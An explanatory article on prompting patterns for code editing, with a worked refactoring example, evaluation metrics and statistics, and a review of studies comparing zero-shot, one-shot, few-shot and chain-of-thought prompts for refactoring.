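# Prompting patterns for code editing: what worked examples and step-by-step instructions change

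## What are zero-shot, one-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts for code?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text it continues. When a programmer wants a model to change existing code, the prompt has to contain that code and a description of the change. Prompting patterns are ways of laying out this request. A *zero-shot* prompt contains the instruction and the code, with no worked example. A *one-shot* prompt adds one worked example, meaning an input and its desired output, such as similar code before and after the same kind of change. A *few-shot* prompt adds several. A *chain-of-thought* prompt asks the model to write out intermediate steps before the final code or answer.

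### What a code edit is

Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, define an edit as a function M(c, I) → c′, where the model M receives code c and an instruction I and returns modified code c′. An edit has to meet the instruction and leave the rest of c alone, whereas new code only has to meet its description because there is no c to preserve. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) includes preservation in its definition, requiring the unchanged portions to keep both their function and their structure.

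A model can pass every test and still fail this second demand. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a function with an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and resampling that the task did not require. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) sort the 7,961 editing tasks in *CodeEditorBench* into debugging, translation, optimisation and adaptation to new requirements. They treat refactoring as part of optimisation, but it should have its own row.

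| Kind of edit | What should change | What should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | The structure of the code | Its behaviour |
| Repair | The faulty behaviour | All other behaviour, and the lines that had no fault |
| Translation | The programming language | The behaviour |
| Changed requirements | What the program does | Whatever the new requirements still need |
| Optimisation | Running time or memory use | The behaviour |

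Some of these edits are tiny. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that optimises production code. One of its typical edits adds a single line that reserves memory for a list before a loop fills it. Programmers also ask for some kinds of edit more often than others. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on real requests collected through a code editor extension. In this benchmark, 43% of the edits add a feature, 27% modify one, 22% fix a bug and 8% optimise. The first two are both changed requirements in the table, so that kind makes up 70%. Refactoring does not appear because the count covers only edits to what the code does or how fast it runs.

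The same patterns apply to the related task of code explanation, where the code stays unchanged and the output is prose, such as a summary of what a function does. A worked example for this task pairs code with a description. *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation* (2026) compares one zero-shot prompt with three one-shot prompts for this task.

### How a prompt acts on the output

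A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as a bracket. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

```
P(answer | prompt) = P(t1 | prompt) × P(t2 | prompt, t1) × P(t3 | prompt, t1, t2) × ...
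```

The probability of each output token depends on the prompt and the tokens generated before it. Any change to the prompt, even to a variable name in an example, can change these probabilities, and a different token early in the output changes the context for all later ones. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

Small changes to a prompt sometimes have large effects. Zhu and colleagues added "keep as much of the original code as possible" to a plain request to fix a function. Across 50 model settings, the average excess edit distance (how much more code the model changed than the minimal repair required, on a normalised scale) fell from 0.195 to 0.131. It changed little for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits. Reordering the same examples could also take GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment test from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, according to an earlier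 finding cited in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

### One edit, four prompts

The following Python function computes a delivery fee in whole cents, with conditionals three deep:

```python
def delivery_fee(order):
    if order is not None:
        if order.cents < 5000:
            if order.express:
                return 1500
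            else:
                return 500
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return None
```

Suppose a programmer wants to refactor the code to remove the nesting without changing any returned value. The one trap is that an order of exactly 5000 cents ships free, so a rewrite that inverts the second test must use `>=`, not `>`.

**Zero-shot.** The prompt contains the instruction and the code.

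```
Rewrite this Python function so that it has no nested if statements.
Do not change what it returns for any input. Output only the code.
```

def delivery_fee(order):
    if order is not None:
        if order.cents < 5000:
            if order.express:
                return 1500
            else:
                return 500
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return None
```

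The instruction specifies the goal but not the form of the code. A chain of `elif` branches, a series of early returns, or one long conditional expression would all satisfy it.

**One-shot.** A worked example now stands between the instruction and the code.

```
Rewrite this Python function so that it has no nested if statements.
Do not change what it returns for any input. Output only the code.

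Before:
def ticket_price(person):
    if person is not None:
        if person.age < 12:
            return 5
        else:
            return 10
    else:
        return None

After:
def ticket_price(person):
    if person is None:
        return None
    if person.age < 12:
        return 5
    return 10

Before:
def delivery_fee(order):
    if order is not None:
        if order.cents < 5000:
            if order.express:
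                return 1500
            else:
                return 500
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return None

After:
```

The example supplies what the instruction left out: early returns, the `None` case first, no `else`, the old function name and no new comments. An answer in that form would be:

```python
def delivery_fee(order):
    if order is None:
        return None
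    if order.cents >= 5000:
        return 0
    if order.express:
        return 1500
    return 500
```

**Few-shot.** Two more examples follow the first.

```
Rewrite this Python function so that it has no nested if statements.
Do not change what it returns for any input. Output only the code.

Before:
def ticket_price(person):
    if person is not None:
        if person.age < 12:
            return 5
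        else:
            return 10
    else:
        return None

After:
def ticket_price(person):
    if person is None:
        return None
    if person.age < 12:
        return 5
    return 10

Before:
def grade(score):
    if score >= 50:
        if score >= 80:
            return "merit"
        else:
            return "pass"
    else:
        return "fail"

After:
def grade(score):
    if score < 50:
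        return "fail"
    if score >= 80:
        return "merit"
    return "pass"

Before:
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18

After:
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18

Before:
def delivery_fee(order):
    if order is not None:
        if order.cents < 5000:
            if order.express:
                return 1500
            else:
                return 500
        else:
            return 0
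    else:
        return None

After:
```

With a single example, it is unclear which features belong to the edit and which are specific to that function. The `grade` example has no `None` check, and it contains a condition that must be inverted from `>=` to `<`, which is the step where the fee function could go wrong. The `is_adult` example has nothing to flatten and is returned unchanged.

**Chain-of-thought.** This version has no examples and asks for written steps.

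```
Rewrite this Python function so that it has no nested if statements.
Do not change what it returns for any input.

First list every path through the function, with its condition and
its return value. Then write the new function so that each path on
the list still returns the same value.

def delivery_fee(order):
    if order is not None:
        if order.cents < 5000:
            if order.express:
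                return 1500
            else:
                return 500
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return None
```

The prompt can't include "Output only the code", because that would leave no room for the steps. A good answer begins with four lines, one for each path, including one which states that an order of 5000 cents or more returns 0. The model then writes the new function as a continuation of text that already contains the correct boundary, though it would continue from a wrong line in the same way.

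A chain-of-thought prompt can also include worked examples, each with reasoning between "Before" and "After". For `grade`, the reasoning might be that scores under 50 fail, that this case can return first, and that `>= 50` then becomes `< 50`.

Published prompts have a similar structure. In *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering*, Paul, Hossain and colleagues (2023) gave models buggy Java code, a reviewer's comment on it and an instruction to apply the comment. Their few-shot prompt puts three solved cases before the same text. Guo and colleagues also use three examples in their few-shot templates, but their zero-shot prompts include a test case with a program input and its expected output. These prompts are still zero-shot because the test case specifies how the finished code should behave but, unlike a worked example, contains no edit.

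### Where the patterns came from

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, brought the terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot into common use for language models. The usual way to fit a model to a task was then fine-tuning, which updates the weights on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. "Few" typically meant 10 to 100, as many as GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would hold. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues called the process in-context learning, but deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training.

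Chain-of-thought prompting began in 2022 as a variant of few-shot prompting. Wei and colleagues added a chain of thought between the input and output of each example. Eight handwritten examples of this kind more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and Google PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, since smaller ones produced fluent but illogical steps. On problems that needed just one step, the effect was very small or negative. The benefit disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer, which fits the way models generate text, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. The idea had a forerunner closer to code in "scratchpads", intermediate computations that Nye and colleagues tried out mainly on programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

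A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step". Their method calls the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then, with the question and that reasoning in the prompt, to produce the answer. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. Eight examples without reasoning gave only 33.8% on MultiArith, while eight with reasoning gave 93.0%. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

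The textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes chain-of-thought as a standard approach, and by 2026 developers had also trained reasoning models, which produce reasoning steps unprompted. But none of the three founding papers tested code editing. An arithmetic problem has a single number as its answer, while an edit may require dozens of lines of output, most of which should match the input. Experiments on code are therefore needed to show whether the gains carry over.

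### Two loose usages

"Shot" counts the worked examples in a prompt, but some papers use it to count attempts. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) contrast "one-shot" with "multiple tries", so the term means one answer without feedback. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of algorithm design, has a "one-shot" setting that allows up to five submissions, with feedback after each failure. In *SAFEdit*, Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues (2026) describe their "zero-shot" baseline as a single prompt and response. Gadesha's introductory page for IBM, *What is one shot prompting?*, uses the phrase "a single example or prompt", which covers both meanings. The two counts are independent, since a researcher can sample five answers from a zero-shot prompt or one answer from a prompt with five examples.

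"Chain-of-thought" is used even more loosely, for almost any prompt with extra guidance. In *An Empirical Study on the Code Refactoring Capability of Large Language Models* (2024), the chain-of-thought prompt lists and defines the kinds of refactoring that human developers had applied to the same code. It also asks for an explanation of the steps taken, but the template ends with a heading for the refactored code, so the model will probably write the code first and explain it afterwards. In that case, the explanation cannot influence the edit. If such a prompt outperforms a zero-shot one, the list is the more likely cause, because it reveals which kinds of refactoring the developers used.

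## How do researchers measure what a prompt does to an edit?

A new prompt can change a model's output a lot without improving it, so researchers have to measure change and improvement separately. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, altered the task descriptions in two code-writing benchmarks and compared ten models' results before and after. They made the wording vaguer, dropped one requirement, or added typing and formatting errors. On HumanEval, which has short descriptions, four results switched from fail to pass for every ten that switched from pass to fail. On LiveCodeBench, whose long competition problems repeat much of their information in constraints and sample cases, nearly equal numbers switched each way (a ratio of 0.99), so pass rates barely moved even though individual results changed. In one problem, deleting the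 upper limit on road lengths led a model to switch from the wrong algorithm to the right one.

*Code Roulette* (2025) measures only how much a model's program changes when typos, synonyms or paraphrases enter the prompt, by comparing the programs' syntax trees. In all four models tested, similarity fell quickly with typos and more slowly with synonyms and paraphrases. Lower similarity does not mean worse code, because two programs with very different trees can both be correct. Models also sample their tokens, so the same prompt can produce different programs on two runs. Any measure of how much a prompt changes the output needs that run-to-run difference as its baseline.

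### Tests and pass@k

The usual measure of improvement is whether the edited code passes a set of tests. The simplest score, pass@1, is the share of first attempts that pass all of them. The more general pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs passes. To estimate it, researchers sample n outputs for a task, count the c outputs that pass, and compute

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
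```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k outputs that contain nothing but failures. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 possible selections and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.3. A tempting shortcut is to take 0.3 as the true chance of success and compute 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, but this gives estimates that are too low on average. The score for a benchmark is the mean over its tasks.

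The choice of k in pass@k can reverse the ranking of two prompts. Suppose prompt A has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while prompt B always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. B scores higher on pass@1 (40% to 30%), but A scores higher on pass@5 (83% to 40%). Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a programmer who takes the first answer. Higher values of k matter when the programmer has a way to find the working answer among several, such as a good test suite.

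Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting code readability improvement with LLMs*, studied edits meant to make Java methods easier to read. They decided against using automated tests to check whether the edits changed behaviour, because many open-source projects have no test for a given method, and existing tests often don't exercise some branches of the code and so miss changes there. Two of the researchers instead read 1,500 edits, 500 from each of three models. They found that behaviour had changed in 11.4% of the edits by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 13.2% of those by GPT-4.1 and 16.2% of those by a fine-tuned version of the Qwen model. One edit removed a line break from a returned string, a change unrelated to readability.

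### Similarity metrics

When there are no tests, researchers often compare the output with a reference text, usually human-written code. Exact match counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference. BLEU counts the short runs of tokens that the two texts share, and CodeBLEU adds comparisons of syntax and data flow. CrystalBLEU ignores runs so common in a programming language that almost any two programs share them.

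All of these measures can give the wrong result on the delivery-fee function from the previous section. A rewrite with `> 5000` in place of `>= 5000` differs from the right answer by only one character, but it charges a customer who should get free shipping. A correct rewrite that uses `elif` branches fails exact match.

In code editing, the input already resembles the reference, so a model that returns the code unchanged will score well on similarity. In the study by Vitale and colleagues, the smallest model without fine-tuning, with half a billion parameters, had the highest CrystalBLEU score (74.3%) and made fewer changes than the larger models. GPT-4.1 scored 54.7%.

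Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting small bugs into working functions, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. Their excess edit distance is

```
E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

C is the faulty code, M is the model's output and G is the known repair. The distance d is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, as a fraction of the longer text. The excess is zero when the output changes as much as the known repair. Three developers compared 100 pairs of repairs that passed the tests. Where they reached a majority, the metric matched their choice 94.8% of the time on which repair was easier to review and 96.9% on which was more faithful to the original. CodeBLEU gave odd results on some of the same repairs. It scored a GPT-4.1 patch that rewrote whole statements above a smaller o4-mini patch that renamed some variables,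 because each renaming breaks several runs of tokens. Edit distance can also mislead. In an audit of repairs with a high excess, about 18% of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes.

### When the metrics and the readers disagree

Readability is harder to measure because there is no smallest correct edit. Vitale and colleagues inspected about 9,500 recommendations in total. For the main comparison, three of the researchers scored four versions of each of 342 methods without knowing whether a developer or a model had written each version.

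| Who made the edit | Exact match with developer | CrystalBLEU | Mean lines changed | Rank by evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.13% | 54.7% | 17.3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, zero-shot | 0.06% | 55.6% | 17.2 | 2 |
| Developer | (reference) | (reference) | 4.3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned | 1.40% | 69.5% | 3.6 | 4 |

The fine-tuned model scored highest on the metrics, but the evaluators ranked it last. It had learned to make small edits like those developers make, and the evaluators preferred larger ones. They chose GPT-4.1's version over the developer's in 64% of comparisons and the developer's in 14%. Readability is partly a matter of taste, and one evaluator's scores hardly agreed with the other two evaluators' scores, but all three produced the same overall ranking.

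The study also includes a small prompting experiment on GPT-4.1. With a zero-shot prompt, 0.13% of the outputs exactly matched what developers had written, or about four of some 3,140 test methods. Adding a definition of readability and other context to the prompt lowered this to 0.06% (about two methods), and adding three worked examples on top of that raised it to 0.38% (about twelve). Two evaluators then compared the outputs for 50 methods and disagreed about whether the few-shot versions were better. One preferred the zero-shot version to the few-shot version by 21 to 7, the other preferred the few-shot version by 20 to 7, and both called the rest ties.

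These evaluators favoured edits four times as large as the developers' own, but the developers who judged bug fixes for Zhu and colleagues favoured small ones. Edit size is a useful measure of quality only when the task has a known small solution.

### Static measures and CodePromptEval

Researchers compute static measures from the code without running it. Tools can count code smells or measure cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Cognitive complexity also penalises nesting. None of these measures can detect a wrong result, so a function that incorrectly returns zero for every input can still get very good complexity scores. They also only loosely track what reviewers want. In the comparison of 100 pairs of repairs, added cognitive complexity matched the majority preference among developers only about 70% of the time.

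Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, measured correctness, similarity and static quality together. Their dataset, CodePromptEval, combines 221 Python tasks with five prompting techniques: examples, an instruction to think step by step, a persona, the function's signature, and a list of available packages. Each technique is either present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations and 7,072 prompts. They ran every prompt three times on GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Mistral-22B, all from 2024.

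This is a full factorial design, so the researchers can estimate the effect of the signature, for example, by comparing the 16 combinations that include it with the 16 that do not. They can also check whether two techniques work better or worse together than apart. However, the tasks involve writing new functions, not editing existing code. The "few-shot" prompts contain two sample inputs of the target function with their outputs, so they resemble a test case more than a worked example.

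Across all prompts, GPT-4o passed 52.2% of the time, Llama3 50.5% and Mistral 46.9%. GPT-4o's pass@1 ranged from 47.1% with the step-by-step instruction alone to 57.5% with the signature and examples. In a regression over all the combinations, the signature helped all three models, while the examples helped GPT-4o and Llama3 but had no significant effect for Mistral. The step-by-step instruction, the persona and the package list had no significant effect on correctness in any model. Combining techniques rarely helped, and the signature and the examples may overlap because both show the function's inputs and outputs.

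The results differed on the other two measures, similarity to the human-written code and code smells. Similarity was low throughout, between 7.5% and 16.8% on CrystalBLEU for Llama3, and examples tended to reduce it even though they raised correctness for that model. Functions from prompts with examples or signatures also had more code smells. With GPT-4o, 71% of the functions from prompts with examples lacked a descriptive docstring, compared with 22% from prompts that combined steps, a persona and packages. That persona was a developer who follows best practices for maintainability, so including it was in effect a request for cleaner code.

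Khojah and colleagues measured quality only on functions that passed their tests, so they compared the techniques on different sets of tasks. If a hard task passes only when the prompt includes the function signature, its complicated solution counts against that technique alone. They think the differences in code smells are too large for this to explain them fully. It would be cleaner to compare two prompts only on tasks where both produce passing code.

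### Is a three-point gap real?

Suppose a researcher tests a model with two prompts on the same 400 repair tasks. The model passes 210 tasks with both prompts and fails 142 with both. It passes another 30 only with prompt A and 18 only with prompt B. The pass rates are 60% for prompt A and 57% for prompt B, a gap of 3 percentage points.

The 352 tasks on which the prompts agree do not help to show which is better. If the prompts were equally good, the other 48 would fall to A or B like coin tosses. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, compares the difference with what coin tosses would produce:

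```
z = (30 − 18) / √(30 + 18) = 12 / 6.93 ≈ 1.73
```

Two equally good prompts would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. That is above the conventional 5% threshold, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points. With the same proportions, the researcher would need roughly 510 tasks to get below the threshold.

Pairing the results by task makes a large difference. An analysis that treated them as two unrelated samples would give a z of only 0.86, because it would count the variation in difficulty between tasks as noise. The number of tasks that pass with one prompt and fail with the other also matters. If A alone had passed 13 tasks and B alone just one, the gap would still be 3 points, but z would be 3.2. Papers that publish only the two pass rates omit the figures readers need to judge the gap. Sampling each of the 400 tasks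 ten times makes each task's result more reliable, but the 4,000 samples are not equivalent to 4,000 separate tasks.

Zhu and colleagues tested a request to preserve the original code. It raised pass@1 by an average of 2.3 points, with a 95% interval of 1.49 to 3.05, and pass@1 rose in 40 of the 50 model settings. They calculated the interval with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the paired results at random many times and recalculates the difference each time. An effect of that size would probably have been too small to detect with 400 tasks and a single model.

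### The winner looks better than it is

Researchers and programmers often try several prompts and keep the one that scores best, which tends to overstate how good that prompt is. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the error of a pass rate near 50% on 625 tasks. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will look about 3 points better than it is. This bias is as large as the whole gap in the example above. It is 1.7 points with three prompts and about 4 with 32.

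Prompts tested on the same tasks share part of their error, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every score. Only the unshared part produces this bias, so the bias is often smaller in practice. It also affects the 10.4-point gap between GPT-4o's best and worst prompts in CodePromptEval, since those are the extremes of 32 combinations. The regression is a better guide because it uses all 32 combinations.

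Running many significance tests causes the same problem. When Vitale and colleagues compared how often their three models changed the behaviour of code, one comparison had a p-value of 0.035, which rose to 0.10 after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

A gap can be real and still have a different cause from the one a paper gives. To attribute it to the prompting pattern, a researcher has to control several other things:

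- Information. Examples often contain facts that the bare instruction lacks. Khojah and colleagues read 40 failed functions and concluded that their examples helped mostly where the description left out edge cases or input and output formats. A sentence with the same facts might have worked as well. The refactoring study whose chain-of-thought prompt listed the developers' own kinds of change has this problem too.
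- Attempts. Both prompts should get the same number of samples, and the same feedback if there is any.
- Output budget. A chain-of-thought answer is longer, and a limit that suits the code alone may cut it off halfway. Even with a generous limit it costs more, so a second useful comparison is with several zero-shot answers for the same number of tokens.
- Answer extraction. A program has to find the code in the model's answer, and if it takes the first block of code, it may pick up a draft from the reasoning. Vitale and colleagues had to tell the models without fine-tuning to return only the updated method, because otherwise they tended to return several.
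- Wording. Each pattern needs several phrasings, so that the result does not depend on one lucky sentence.
- Leakage. Worked examples should come from different projects than the test tasks. The fine-tuned model in the readability study matched 1.40% of developers' edits with projects kept apart, and 14.4% when a random split put edits from the same project on both sides. That was leakage through training, but an example in a prompt can give away an answer in the same manner.

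There is plenty of evidence on wording, but most of it concerns new code. Khojah and colleagues first told the models that a function "uses the following packages", but the list covered the whole class, and the models made errors with packages that the function did not need. Saying instead that the function had access to the packages but did not necessarily use them reduced the problem. If the researchers had tested only the first wording, they might have concluded that package lists do harm. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a rewritten description had both positive and negative effects across three deployments, so a prompt that helps one system may harm another.

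Larger drops tend to come from missing information. Ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions lowered pass@1 by 20–40%, according to an earlier study cited in *From Failing to Passing* (2026). To isolate the effect of wording, researchers need prompt variants with the same meaning. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) used 14,760 of them, or 90 for each HumanEval task, and drew 16 samples from each variant. Few studies of editing use nearly that many, but Zhu and colleagues tested paraphrases of their prompts and found that the request to preserve code still helped. Edits may be less sensitive to wording than new code is, because the existing code already specifies most of what the program should do. This is a guess, though it would fit the LiveCodeBench result.

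### Fixed, average or best prompt?

Organisations that test AI systems want to know what a model can do, and a poor prompt can hide it. They call the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring an ability out "elicitation". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends choosing prompts according to the question being asked. To find out whether a specific prompt works better, an evaluator should hold prompts and settings constant, which for a comparison of patterns means changing only the pattern. To find out what the model is capable of, an evaluator should look for the prompt that gets the best performance.

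That search needs protection from the selection bias described above. The guidance suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, with no overlap. Evaluators should also record the settings they discarded and report the result's uncertainty. Splitting the tasks makes the final comparison less precise. Out of 400 tasks, about 100 would remain for it, and the standard error of the paired gap in the earlier example would double to about 3.5 points. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a researcher comparing two or three prompts would do better with a smaller tuning set.

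The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks for a baseline, a pilot study and reports of negative results. It also tells evaluators to try every prompting technique that could help, including chain-of-thought. The institute mainly worries that it might underestimate a dangerous ability, so it wants to measure models with the best prompt. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar case for developers choosing a model for an application. They can adapt the prompt to the model, so a ranking based on one fixed prompt may lead them to choose the wrong model. *Beyond Leaderboards* also tunes the prompt, but it compares every variant with a baseline prompt and records the gain.

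None of this guidance includes a rule for averaging results over different wordings. But for a programmer who types a request once and never tunes it, the mean over several plausible wordings, reported with its spread, is the best estimate of what they will get. To support a general claim that worked examples help with refactoring, researchers also need to vary the examples as well as the wording and report the mean and spread, because a comparison of two prompts is evidence about those two prompts only.

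## Do examples or step-by-step instructions improve refactoring?

Worked examples and extra instructions usually help a little with refactoring, but the best-performing prompts often include facts about the desired edit that the zero-shot prompt lacks. The most direct comparison is *An Empirical Study on the Code Refactoring Capability of Large Language Models* (2024), by Jonathan Cordeiro, Shayan Noei and Ying Zou. They later repeated the work with stronger models, and a different prompt performed best.

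### Three prompts for StarCoder2

Cordeiro and colleagues used StarCoder2, an open model from 2024 with 15 billion parameters. Its training data is public, so they could pick 30 open-source Java projects that were not in it. They took 5,194 commits (saved sets of changes) from these projects in which every changed line belonged to a refactoring. The model had to refactor the code as it stood before each commit, so the researchers could compare its edit with the developer's.

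To check behaviour, the researchers generated tests with EvoSuite, a tool that records what existing code does and turns it into assertions. They inspected a random sample of 381 tests, found that 348 worked, and filtered out tests that matched known patterns of failure. Generated tests suit refactoring well because the old code defines the right behaviour. But the tests call methods by their old names, so a rewrite that renames a public method can fail even if every result is the same. The developers' edits all passed because the researchers selected only commits that passed.

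They measured quality by counting code smells with a tool that detects 46 kinds and by calculating 11 metrics of complexity, coupling, cohesion and modularity.

| Prompt | Rewrites that passed the tests | Smells removed | Average improvement in the 11 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28.36% | 39.45% | 19.32% |
| Chain-of-thought | 32.22% | 42.34% | 19.99% |
| One-shot | 34.51% | 42.97% | 20.15% |

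Compared with the zero-shot prompt, the worked example raised the pass rate by 6.15 points and the chain-of-thought prompt raised it by 3.86. Even with the example, about two thirds of the rewrites failed. Smell removal improved by 3.52 points with the example and 2.89 with chain-of-thought, while the code metrics moved by less than one point. A clustering test ranked both prompts above the zero-shot prompt for smell removal, but the researchers did not apply it to the pass rates.

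Like CodePromptEval, the StarCoder2 study counted smells only in rewrites that passed their tests, so each prompt's score comes from a different set of files. The same problem affects its comparison with developers. StarCoder2 removed 44.4% of the smells when the researchers kept the best of five outputs, and developers removed 24.3%, but the model's figure leaves out the code it failed on. Developers may also have had aims other than reducing the number of detected smells. They did better than the model on smells that involve several classes, such as broken modularisation, while the model did better on local ones, such as long statements and unexplained numbers.

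Cordeiro and colleagues also report that the chain-of-thought prompt produced seven kinds of refactoring that the zero-shot prompt never did, including Extract Method (moving part of a method into a new one) and Rename Method. This seems inconsistent with another result in the same paper, that StarCoder2 with the zero-shot prompt used those two kinds more often than the developers did.

### What the richer prompts gave away

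The zero-shot prompt defines refactoring in general terms and asks for a refactored version of the code, without naming a kind of change. The chain-of-thought prompt adds a list of the refactorings that developers had made in the same commit, and the 3.86 points are best attributed to this list.

The list could raise the pass rate simply because it contains kinds of change already known to pass the tests, as every developer edit in the sample had done. Without the list, a model might choose a sensible refactoring that fails them. The result is still useful to programmers who already know which refactoring they want, because they can name it in the prompt. It is less relevant when a programmer asks the model to "clean this up" and wants it to find the problem.

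The one-shot prompt has a similar flaw. Its example is a developer's edit of the same refactoring type as the commit to be refactored, so it also reveals what kind of change to make. It may reveal more, because the researchers describe the example as one "that uses the same refactoring type on the commit the LLM will refactor", which could mean that it came from the same commit. If a developer renamed a class and updated a dozen files that use it, the before and after versions of one file would show the new class name needed in all the others. The prompt probably did not contain the finished version of the target file, since a model that copied it would have passed far more than 34.51% of the time.

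Two more prompts would have separated these effects. The first would name the refactoring without giving an example. If it did as well as the one-shot prompt, the example would have helped mainly by telling the model which refactoring to do. The second would give an example of an unrelated refactoring from another project. If that also helped, the benefit would have more to do with format, such as returning a complete file with its imports.

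### Five outputs from the plain prompt

Cordeiro and colleagues also found that pass@k for the zero-shot prompt rose from 28.4% with one output to 48.5% with three and 57.2% with five. That 28.8-point gain is nearly five times the gain from the worked example.

If every file had the same 28.4% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed on 81% of files. The actual figure is much lower, so some files must fail almost every time. Extra attempts help little with those files, and a better prompt might help more.

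Generating five outputs uses five times as many output tokens as generating one, whereas adding an example only lengthens the input. It also requires a way to pick an output that works. This is easier for refactoring than for bug fixing or new features, because a tool can generate tests from the code before the edit, as EvoSuite did. When several outputs passed, the researchers kept the one that removed the most smells, which explains some of the improvement in smell reduction from 39.5% to 44.4%.

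The paper recommends combining one-shot prompting with several outputs per file, but the researchers never tested the combination. They generated all the extra outputs with the zero-shot prompt. The two gains might overlap. If the example mainly helps on files where the zero-shot prompt succeeds on its second or third try, it would add little to pass@5. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, did better than with a one-shot prompt when the prompt had them criticise and improve their answers.

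### The later version reverses the order

The later version of *An Empirical Study on the Code Refactoring Capability of Large Language Models* adds GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. The consultancy OwnYourAI has published a summary that breaks down results by prompt for three models.

| Model | Prompt | Rewrites that passed the tests | Median share of smells removed |
|---|---|---|---|
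| StarCoder2 | Zero-shot | 33.4% | 5.12% |
| StarCoder2 | One-shot | 33.7% | 4.98% |
| StarCoder2 | Chain-of-thought | 35.1% | 7.05% |
| LLaMA 3 | Zero-shot | 73.4% | 15.82% |
| LLaMA 3 | One-shot | 73.7% | 15.42% |
| LLaMA 3 | Chain-of-thought | 74.7% | 15.66% |
| "GPT-4" | Zero-shot | 78.7% | 6.82% |
| "GPT-4" | One-shot | 79.3% | 6.75% |
| "GPT-4" | Chain-of-thought | 80.1% | 6.90% |

The rows labelled "GPT-4" probably refer to GPT-4o-mini. Their code smell figures are close to the summary's 6.78% for that model with five outputs, and far from GPT-4o's 12.21%. The DeepSeek-V3 results are not broken down by prompt.

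The original ordering does not hold. The chain-of-thought prompt now has the highest pass rate for all three models, and the one-shot prompt's lead over zero-shot has shrunk from 6.15 points to between 0.3 and 0.6. The one-shot prompt also ranks last on smell removal every time. The chain-of-thought gains are modest, at 1.3 to 1.7 points. With thousands of files, a gap of that size can be real yet too small for a programmer to notice.

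A change in the examples might explain why the one-shot gain almost disappeared. The new prompt is listed in the summary as "One-shot RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation), in which a program searches a collection for a suitable example. If the original examples came from the same commit as the target and the retrieved ones did not, most of the original gain may have been leakage. This is only a possibility, because other parts of the experiment changed too. StarCoder2's zero-shot pass rate rose by five points between versions, more than any prompt effect in the new table. The developers' median smell reduction fell from 23.5% to 1.65%, and since prompts don't affect that figure, the sample or the way of counting must have changed. Because of these differences, only comparisons within each version are safe.

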